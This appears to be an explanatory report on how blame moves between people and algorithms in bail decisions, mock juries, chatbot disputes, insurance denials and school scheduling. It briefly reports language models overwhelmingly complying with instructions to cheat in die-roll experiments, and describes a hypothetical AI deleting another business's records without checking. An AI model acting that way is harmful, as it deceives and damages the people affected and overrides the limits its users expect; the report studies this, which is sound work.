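The first experiment had 2,765 respondents in two samples chosen to resemble the American population. On a 100-point scale, they blamed the judge about 9 points more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for overriding it. The probation officer's advice had much the same effect. Respondents also blamed an algorithm that had recommended probation, but this did not reduce their blame for the judge. The second experiment, with 1,423 people, found differences in the same direction that were too small to distinguish from zero. Together, the results suggest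 that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, but they are only weak evidence that it increased the blame.

An official may adopt an algorithm to justify hard decisions and then be blamed for relying on it. When the judge followed the algorithm, respondents were more likely to say that the judge should have used more personal judgment, and those who said this blamed the judge more. One respondent said that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because other differences between respondents could have produced the pattern. The overall effect it is meant to explain was also uncertain.

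A judge who overrides the algorithm also risks blame, and how much depends on the audience. Respondents who trusted experts most blamed such a judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. A judge who worries mainly about colleagues and newspaper editors may therefore have better reason to follow the algorithm than one who worries about the average voter.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) summarises research in which participants held a biased decision-maker less responsible if that person had received input from an AI. Input from a human adviser reduced responsibility about as much. The scenarios covered courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Both sets of experiments suggest that an algorithm protects decision-makers from blame no better than a human adviser does, but their results conflict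 on whether either protects them at all. The kind of failure may explain the conflict. When a decision looks biased, the bias could have come from the adviser, so people have something else to blame, whereas in the drunk-driving story the judge clearly chose to take a chance on the driver.

### Bail in Kentucky

Judges could also believe that following a recommendation protects them from blame, even if the public doesn't blame them any less. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Officials scored arrested people from 0 to 24 on a checklist and could then tell a judge by phone whether the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law left the scoring unchanged but added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants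 without money bail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received this lenient kind of bail. Their rate then rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Albright also found that among defendants who scored just above or below the line between moderate and high risk, lenient decisions rose by 6.2 points from a baseline of 16%, or about 40%.

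Part of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. Adjusted for the remaining cases, the increase in lenient decisions due to the recommendation itself was 30–40% in borderline cases. The 50% figure for these cases comes from earlier versions of the paper, including Albright (2024).

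To explain the change, Albright models a judge who wants to avoid criticism. The judge requires money when

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

The left side is the criticism a judge expects for releasing the defendant without requiring money, and the right side is the criticism the judge expects for requiring money, which some defendants can't pay. The model sets criticism for the defendant's misconduct at zero if the judge was harsh, since nobody can then accuse the judge of leniency.

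Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge rates the resulting criticism at 10. Release then has an expected downside of 2. Requiring money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge rates detention at 3, so its expected downside is 1.5 and the judge requires bail. Now suppose a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame, so that the criticism falls from 10 to 6. The expected downside of release drops to 1.2, and the judge releases the same defendant without changing their view of the risk.

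Judges in Kentucky already had the predictions, so the recommendations should have changed nothing if they mattered only because they conveyed predictions. The fact that they had an effect makes the model plausible, but there are possible explanations other than blame avoidance. The legislature had told judges what it wanted, and some may have obeyed. Others may have been persuaded that they were detaining too many people. Overriding the recommendation also took a little more effort than following it. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points even among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Those defendants are the least likely to embarrass a judge, so obedience explains their treatment at least as well as fear of blame does. Albright did not measure the criticism that judges expected or received, and says only that the results are consistent with lower liability.

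Judges' behavior around elections is more direct evidence that they care about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The timing suggests that public scrutiny affected them more than any new faith in the algorithm. But the judges may simply have wanted to look tough before the election, in which case the algorithm's advice happened to match what they would have done anyway.

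According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings suggest that many judges either saw no protection from blame in the recommendations or didn't want it. They don't contradict Albright, who measured initial bail decisions.

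Kentucky's recommendation also reflected a value choice. Legislators recommended leniency for risk scores below 14, the low and moderate categories, which covered about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases, and recommending leniency only for scores below 4 would have matched that rate. By choosing the higher threshold, legislators accepted some additional risk to the public to reduce detention. People who blame the algorithm when a released defendant commits a crime overlook both the legislators who chose the threshold and the judge who followed it.

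### The chatbot's colleagues

Customer-service agents can shift blame by telling an annoyed customer that the chatbot got it wrong. Chen, Yang and Fu (2025), in *AI as A Scapegoat*, examine how this affects customers' ratings of the service and their decisions to buy. They study a Chinese company that uses a chatbot alongside human agents on the shopping platform Taobao.

Simply comparing ratings would be misleading, because agents probably blame the chatbot more often in conversations that have already gone badly. Chen and colleagues therefore use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how often agents blame the chatbot but has no other effect on how customers respond. Their abstract describes this method but not the results, so the study is evidence that researchers take the behaviour seriously, but not that it works.

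Even a convincing effect on ratings would not show whether the agents were telling the truth. Chatbots make mistakes, and an agent who points one out gives the company useful information. To identify displaced blame, researchers would have to read the earlier part of the conversation and check whether the chatbot had caused the problem.

### What reaches the overseer

Blaming a machine seems to change how people judge themselves more than how others judge them. There is decent evidence that people judge themselves more gently when an AI has approved of what they did, and that they cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. The evidence that victims judge them less harshly is weak, and the evidence about the public is mixed. None of these studies checked whether the shifted blame showed up in complaint files or audits, so any effect on oversight has to be inferred.

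One likely effect is that decision-makers record fewer reasons. In Kentucky, judges had to explain themselves when they overrode the recommendation but not when they followed it. An overseer could find out why judges disagreed with the recommendation, but not whether those who agreed had thought about the case or just wanted protection from blame. An auditor who saw lenient decisions rise after June 2011 might also misread this agreement as new trust in the risk scores, although most judges had been using the same scores all along.

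Developers can also shift blame onto the people who use their products. Albright recalls that when Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the care algorithm, its manufacturer replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients. That may be true, but the bail decisions suggest that a recommendation can strongly influence people even when they have plenty of other information. If the doctor blames the algorithm and the company blames the doctor, a patient's complaint can go unanswered.

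Delegating to a machine may also remove a person who could report misconduct. When people in the die-roll experiments asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The language models overwhelmingly complied, though all of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since been superseded. An employee who refuses an order can also tell the overseer what the manager wanted. If a machine complies instead, the overseer has to find the instruction in the records, and if the manager only turned a dial towards profit, the records will contain no explicit order to cheat.

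Some errors remain hidden even when every record is honest. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a detained person would have stayed out of trouble, so the feedback favours detention whoever gets the blame. Overseers can still at least find out how much a recommendation changes decisions. A judge could record a provisional decision before hearing the recommendation and a final one afterwards. Auditors could then count how often judges changed their minds, and ask them why.

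## Mock juries and lawsuits: where blame goes when a machine cannot bear it

Blame determines who pays in a lawsuit, whereas blame ratings in most experiments have no consequences for anyone. A verdict also provides feedback for oversight, because deployers learn what courts regard as careless and may have to pay if they don't change it. A company that pays damages because its AI deleted somebody's files will probably make the AI ask before deleting anything. The company has less reason to make that change if the jury puts most of the fault on the person who lost the files.

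An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay damages. Jurors who think it was partly to blame have to assign its share of the fault to someone else, and the verdict won't show that they did.

### Taking the machine off the verdict form

To see where that share goes, Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, act as mock jurors. They first learned to count an act as fault only if it was careless, the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it, and an observer could have foreseen that kind of harm. Each juror then judged two of four invented cases, each with a victim who had lost $100,000 and was suing both the user of an AI system and the company that had built and deployed it.

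- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice, using an AI system for one recording and ordinary software for the rest. A scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition followed a diet written by an AI and a friend's own advice to fast. He ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor first, and the fasting damaged his kidneys.
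- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduced long passages for strangers. The publisher cancelled the book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted the records of an electronics shop that shared the server.

In the first phase, jurors divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise the percentages while a calculator showed the result.

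Of the 190 jurors who passed an attention check in both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors blamed the AI more often where it had done something harmful, in about 40% of judgements in the manuscript case and 37% in the data case, compared with 16% in the kidnapping case and 10% in the diet case. In the diet case, the victim's doctor had testified that the AI's plan was safe, so blaming the AI is hard to defend.

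Jurors meant different things when they blamed the AI. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the shop's records "without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". An overseer would examine the company's design after hearing the second juror's explanation, but might examine only the AI if they had just the first.

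### Two ways to measure a leak

Blame leakage occurs when an AI system cannot be held at fault and blame moves from it to its user or victim instead of its deployer. Three jurors in the manuscript case show why the size of the leakage depends on how one measures it. All three first assigned 40% of the fault to the deployer, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim.

The absolute measure assumes the deployer should take on the AI's whole 15%, for a total of 55%. Any increase in the victim's and user's combined share counts as leakage. The proportional measure multiplies each of the three remaining parties' shares by 100/85, which keeps the ratios between them the same. The victim's share becomes about 12%, the deployer's 47% and the user's 41%, and only a shift beyond those figures counts as leakage.

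| Second division: victim / deployer / user | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Victim recovers if both defendants can pay | Victim recovers if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | None | None | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | 8 points | None | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | 25 points | 17 points | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The amounts assume that the victim's own share reduces the damages and that each defendant pays only for its own share. The third juror's leakage of 25 points exceeds the AI's original share because this juror also cut the deployer's share by 10 points. Removing the AI from the list seems to have prompted the juror to rethink the whole case.

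Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 judgements. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). This count excludes two judgements that had given the AI all the fault, because they left no ratios to preserve.

The larger figure is a problem only if the deployer should absorb everything. Nguyen and colleagues offer two arguments for that view without committing to it. In the first, they treat the AI as an employee. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. In the second, they treat the AI as a product, whose manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the cost over its customers.

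Neither argument fits the kidnapping and diet cases very well, because the researchers wrote them so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Those two cases account for 25 of the 97 judgements, calculated from the published percentages. A juror who first blamed the AI for the kidney damage and then moved its share of the blame to the friend who had recommended fasting would be correcting a mistake, but the absolute measure would count this as a leak.

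The proportional figure is therefore better evidence that the machine's share of the blame goes to the wrong people. American courts also commonly use proportional rescaling when one wrongdoer can't pay. But no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the 26 cases may be jurors who simply changed their minds. The jurors also decided alone, without the debate a real jury would have had.

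When the user does get blamed, the result resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, with a customer in place of the operator. However, all four cases concern negligence rather than value conflicts. Somebody could have made a backup or phoned to check without sacrificing anyone's legitimate interests. The manuscript case comes closest to a value conflict, because the company trained its AI on users' uploads unless they opted out, which presumably improved the product but reduced users' privacy. Jurors who blamed the AI for reproducing the novel were partly blaming it for that policy. But the experiment didn't vary the policy, so it can't show how jurors would treat a trade-off that a company had made openly.

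### When jurors see the money

The third phase tested whether jurors change their findings to get victims paid. Some American rules have what Nguyen and colleagues call liability cliffs. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them, even one who is only 1% at fault. Some states apply this second rule only to defendants with a majority of the fault.

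Jurors who learned about a cliff moved a party across it in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned only about rules without cliffs. None of the four rules tested had a clear effect by itself. Together they raised the share of findings favouring the victim by about four percentage points, which was only just statistically significant.

The explanations from jurors who did cross the threshold are more worrying for anyone who wants to learn from a verdict. One juror raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could owe everything, and justified this by assuming that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe. The case included no such fact. A company that believed this explanation might rewrite its privacy notice, when the juror may simply have wanted the novelist to be paid.

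Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. In the last row of the table, this would let the victim collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000 if the user had no money. It wouldn't restore the $15,000 the victim lost when the juror raised the victim's own share. Deployers would have a stronger incentive to add safeguards, but the amount they paid would be a poorer measure of their fault. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that the rule could burden smaller companies.

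### An airline and its chatbot

In a real case, Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot and failed. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. Another page of its website stated the policy correctly.

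In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the argument remarkable. The member rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

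Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, which would have moved the blame to him. The tribunal rejected that too, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

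Air Canada bore all of the blame here, although one adjudicator giving written reasons is very different from a jury, and small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy, and Moffatt's complaint identified the error a year before the decision. An employee had already admitted to "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The complaint was therefore enough to alert the airline, but it took a ruling to make the airline pay. Neither the complaint nor the ruling dealt with whether bereaved people should have to apply before they travel. A corrected chatbot would describe the policy accurately to the next passenger in Moffatt's position, but that passenger still wouldn't get a refund.

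### The UnitedHealth case

A much larger lawsuit remains undecided. In November 2023 families of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people, sued UnitedHealth Group over a program called nH Predict. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the program compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

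UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies almost all of the allegations. Killoran and Park report the company's position that nH Predict was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. But according to internal documents cited by Potter, naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the program, set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, people may have made the decisions, but their managers had left them little room to disagree with the program. Patients who blamed only the algorithm would overlook the managers who set the target.

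The court dismissed most of the claims in February 2025. According to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, it let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions, and that the plaintiffs think using nH Predict broke this promise. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether the program was meant to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. By August the plaintiffs were also seeking compensation for inflated premiums. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026),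 they argue that customers would have paid less if they had known nH Predict would replace the promised review.

These claims don't depend on whether nH Predict is accurate. If an insurer promised that a clinician would make the decision and then let a program make it, it would have broken its promise even if the program predicted every patient's needs perfectly. The remaining claims are therefore mainly about choices that people at the company made, although much of the publicity has been about a faulty machine.

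UnitedHealth's listed defences include that the patients' own negligence contributed to their injuries, that third parties contributed to them, and that some patients never completed the appeals process. Any of these could shift responsibility away from the company, much as the mock jurors did. But lawyers routinely list every defence they might want later, so the list is weak evidence of what UnitedHealth will argue at trial.

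The case is not close to trial. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court told both sides on 1 September to propose extensions (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

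### What appeals reveal

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. Potter traces the figure to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. But only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nobody checking the other 9,980. If all the appeals were decided correctly, anywhere from 18 to 9,998 of the denials could have been wrong.

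Where the true number lies depends on who appeals. Let *e* be the share of all denials that are wrong, and let *r* be how many times likelier a wrongly denied patient is to appeal than a rightly denied one. The odds that an appealed denial is wrong are then

*e*/(1 − *e*) × *r*

A 90% reversal rate means odds of nine to one, which are compatible with very different values of *e*:

| How much likelier wrongly denied patients are to appeal (*r*) | Share of all denials that are wrong (*e*) |
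|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 9 times as likely | 50% |
| 81 times as likely | 10% |

People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so 90% may well be too high. But the patients who most need care may be the least able to appeal, which would make the true figure higher.

Even the correct value of *e* wouldn't be the program's error rate, because it leaves out every case in which the insurer approved care. An appeal can also succeed because the family sent in a missing medical record or because the second reviewer was more generous than the first. And if staff made the decisions, as UnitedHealth maintains, some of the errors are theirs.

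Potter's figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market in 2023 are more informative because more people appealed. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers eventually reversed roughly one denial in ten, or about 300,000. That is a fairly solid minimum for how often denials were reversed, but it covers all kinds of care and isn't specific to decisions made with software.

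An insurer that reverses 18 denials out of 10,000 still saves money on the other 9,982, so appeals alone give it little financial reason to change the program or the staff's targets. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth counted on appeals being this rare.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. An overseer could have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. The doctors could also record something appeal statistics don't show, which is whether each wrong denial began with the prediction, a reviewer who followed it too closely, or the plan's own rules.

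A class action could give patients who never appealed a chance of compensation. But if UnitedHealth's defence that patients had not finished their appeals succeeded, many of them could be excluded, and the court would hear mainly from the unusual few who had appealed.

### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

The company in the mock-jury cases had both built and deployed its AI, so jurors never had to choose between a developer and a deployer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Colorado law, passed in May 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, that covers cases where the two are different organisations. It divides fault between them according to how much each did wrong, in lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

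If the rule were applied to a care algorithm like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a court would have to examine both the manufacturer's decision to predict cost and the health systems' decision to rely on the scores. Overseers need evidence about who made each choice, and neither side could end the discussion by pointing to the algorithm. But the rule covers only discrimination, so it wouldn't help patients who objected that their insurer had put low premiums ahead of long stays in rehabilitation, unless they could show unlawful discrimination against them.

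The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which Nguyen and colleagues also discuss, treats AI systems as products. If a system is released on or after 9 December 2026, a person it injures doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the person can collect the full amount from any of them. These rules make compensation easier to get, but the person may collect from whichever company has the most money, so the payment is poor evidence of which company should change its product.

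Both rules still require something the law recognizes as having gone wrong. If a system makes an unpopular trade-off exactly as its designers intended, the people it disadvantages have to persuade a court that the trade-off itself was discriminatory or made the product defective. Otherwise, they have to complain to whoever set the objective.

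## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

In December 2017 Boston's public schools published new start times that an algorithm had helped to choose. Parents blamed both the algorithm and the officials who had set its objective, and they complained to those officials directly. The city withdrew the plan about two weeks later. Members of the team that built the algorithm later helped San Francisco change its start times, and most of the elementary families and staff surveyed afterwards approved.

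### Why somebody had to start early

A school bus in Boston serves several schools, so start times are staggered at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a Boston Public Schools presentation to the city's School Committee, reports a survey in which the most popular range was 8:00 to 8:30, close to the middle slot.

Suppose a district has to make 300 bus runs each morning and has 100 buses, each of which can make three runs. Each of the three time slots must then have 100 runs. If the district moves 80 high school runs from the early slot to later ones, it must move 80 runs for other schools into the early slot unless it pays for more buses.

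Boston had given most of the early starts to teenagers. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary students started at 8:00 or before, which the American Academy of Pediatrics considers too early. A third of elementary students didn't get out until about 4:10, and some walked home in the dark. Schools in whiter and richer areas were more likely to start between 8:00 and 9:00. The city had last reorganised its start times in 1990.

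### What officials asked for

In spring 2017 the district held a contest with $15,000 in prize money for programs that could route buses and set start times. Professor Dimitris Bertsimas and doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won. Their routing program removed about 50 buses and saved $3 million to $5 million a year.

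Officials wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer young children to finish after 4:00, priority for pupils with special needs, lower bus costs and a fairer distribution of popular start times. The law professor Ellen Goodman notes in The Regulatory Review that administrators told the School Committee they had put these goals ahead of others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

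The committee unanimously approved the policy on 6 December, and families saw the new times the next evening. The plan changed start times at 105 of the city's 125 schools.

| Share of pupils | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8:00 | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White pupils up to sixth grade starting before 8:00 | 10% | 49% |

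The last row comes from Boston magazine's *Civil Rights Groups Weigh-In on Boston School Start Time Changes*, which also reports that early starts would become more common in every racial group. The algorithm had done well on its stated objective, but seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, some moving from 9:30 to 7:15.

### What parents said about the algorithm

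At a packed committee meeting, parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". One told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." An online petition attracted nearly 9,000 signatures.

Much of the anger was about time and money. When an elementary school finishes at 1:55, working parents have to arrange care for the rest of the afternoon. One parent calculated that after-school care for two children at a local YMCA cost more than $700 a month. The plan could have saved the district up to $15 million a year, partly at families' expense.

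One complaint may have identified a real fault. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* describes the Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils from kindergarten to twelfth grade. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children, but the Henderson's start moved from 8:30 to 7:15. One parent said, "I question the human aspect of the algorithm," and wondered whether anybody had considered what kind of school it was.

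If the program was supposed to protect the Henderson and failed to, she had found a fault. But the school teaches both teenagers, whom the district wanted to start later, and young children, whom it wanted to finish earlier, so its start time may have come from a conflict between these two aims. Officials could have checked how the program treated the school. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, replied with a general statement about research on start times, and the district's published suggestions for coping did not include rerunning the program for a single school.

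Many critics blamed both the algorithm and the officials. In the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, parents and students condemned a "soul-less algorithm" but also complained that officials had never asked whether young children should start school earlier. QUEST, a parents' group, asked why people had blamed algorithms for political decisions.

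Politicians also objected to the plan. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. She wanted the district to explain how staggered start times affected bus costs, and threatened to vote against its budget. On 15 December Chang called the policy "sound" but delayed the final schedule until January. A week later he withdrew the plan. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He resigned the following June, and the *Boston Globe* later reported that the failed plan had played a role.

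### Ito changes his mind

On the day of the withdrawal, the *Globe* published "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", by Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. They argued that critics should direct their anger at the political process that had decided which interests to favour.

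In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito explains that he later partly changed his mind. The algorithm's designers asked to meet him and Crockford, and showed them a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where about 15% of families are white. The designers also explained that the old schedule was unfair, mostly to poorer families, and that they had tried to correct this. Ito came to think that the plan was better for most people and that parents would have agreed if they had understood its aims. He still thought the designers could have prevented some of the worst results, such as school days ending at 1:30.

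A photograph is weak evidence of what absent families wanted. Parents with inflexible jobs may find it hard to attend a protest, and the people who showed Ito the picture had designed the plan. Still, he was right to ask who was missing. Families who liked their new times had little reason to march, but many high school students and their parents celebrated online.

The opposition of civil rights groups is a bigger problem for his revised view. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups supported later starts for high schools but opposed the plan. They argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs, so they have less freedom to change their working hours and less money for childcare. The same timetable change could therefore hurt them more. The groups blamed the district, the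 School Committee and the mayor, and their statement never mentions an algorithm.

The two sides also chose different figures. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00 under the plan, compared with at most 39% of any group before it. The civil rights groups pointed out that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino *elementary* pupils would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers all ages and the plan gave many of the popular start times to teenagers.

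The two sides also meant different things by equity. The district measured whether each group got a similar share of good start times, while the civil rights groups cared about how well families could cope with the change. An algorithm can pursue either aim, but somebody has to choose between them. Ito's claim that the plan was better for most people depends on that choice. Nobody had asked a representative sample of families what they thought of the actual schedule.

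### What the protest could have taught the city

The complaints made it fairly clear that families cared about how much their start time changed, as well as the new time itself. Two parents might both think 7:30 is a reasonable start time, but the one whose child already starts then has nothing to rearrange, while the one whose child starts at 9:30 may have to change jobs.

The district's survey could not detect this difference. The district had asked 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff how much they liked each start time from 7:00 to 9:30. According to a *Globe* report quoted in Slashdot's *MIT's Elegant Schoolbus Algorithm Was No Match For Angry Parents*, officials never directly asked families about changes as large as those the algorithm proposed. The problem therefore became clear only when parents protested.

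Blaming the algorithm doesn't seem to have misled the city about what was wrong. In his letter, Chang correctly identified disruption as the main complaint, and he did not claim that the software had malfunctioned. But by saying the disruption was greater than "we intended", he made it sound like an accident, although his administrators had ranked other goals above avoiding it. He may not have foreseen how large the changes would be when he set those priorities, but he knew by the time the district published the schedule.

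The city could have responded by changing the objective. The program took about 30 minutes to produce a schedule, so officials could have added Wu's one-hour limit and published the effect on bus costs, teenagers' start times and fairness. Goodman thinks that giving more weight to stability might have won more support but made the schedule less equitable. She also accepts that too many families might have rejected the change however well the city explained it.

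In Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), a district official said the start-time program let staff understand "the cost and equity effects" of a policy change. Families had no such tool. Goodman observes that the contest hadn't asked for one, so the winners had no reason to build it. In September 2018 the *Globe* published a simulation that let readers see how costs, parents' preferences and students' health affected one another, but the plan had been abandoned nine months earlier.

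Withdrawing the plan was also a choice about who would lose out. Teenagers kept starting school early, and many young children kept finishing after 4:00. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the decision but acknowledged that it would be hard on schools that finished late and on families who had looked forward to later high school starts. A district that judged its success by counting angry messages could easily have overlooked these people, because they had already adapted to a bad schedule.

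It is harder to say whether the attacks on the algorithm made a revised plan politically impossible. Goodman calls the algorithm a scapegoat for anger about the change and its suddenness. Yet the district kept the same team's bus routes, so it had not given up on algorithms. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) argues that the algorithm intensified a human conflict by making the choices stark. Before the algorithm, few parents had realised that starting high schools later would mean starting younger children earlier.

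### Thousands of schedules in San Francisco

San Francisco's school district contacted Delarue in December 2020. A state law required that, by autumn 2022, high schools start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. The district changed the schedule of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year on transport (Delarue, Lian and Martin, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, *Management Science*, January 2026).

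The researchers used interactive optimisation, in which people repeatedly change what they ask of a program after seeing what it produces. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, they first replaced the detailed calculation of bus costs with a simpler approximation, which let the program produce a schedule in tens of seconds. They then looked for schedules that were good enough to keep bus costs under control, rather than only the best one, which left a few thousand options.

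Officials explored these options in a Google spreadsheet, where they ticked boxes to add requirements and saw the best schedules that met them. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), they could compare the effects on transport costs, community preferences and existing routines. An official who wanted to protect one group of schools could see at once how that would affect the rest of the district, then keep or drop the requirement.

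Accepting "good enough" schedules matters as much as the spreadsheet. If the program returns only the cheapest schedule, any objection to it looks like a demand for more money. If it returns 2,000 schedules that cost nearly the same but affect different families, officials have to choose between them for reasons other than cost, and they know that they are choosing. By April 2021 they had settled on start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The schedule also gave many nearby elementary schools matching finish times so their teachers could train together.

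It is less clear how much families took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) says parents and principals also used the tools, but the *Management Science* abstract and Darden's account mention only policymakers. The district invited elementary and K-8 families and staff to take a survey about the new times only after the schedule had been in force for most of a school year (SFUSD, 2022).

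INFORMS says a majority of nearly 28,000 people surveyed approved of the changes. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of the survey, counts 6,304 responses, so the larger figure may include people who didn't reply. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5, with 3.41 among Asian families, 3.24 among white families and 2.98 among African American families. It was 4.09 among parents whose school had their first choice of the three start times, 2.73 among those with their second choice and 1.84 among those with their third.

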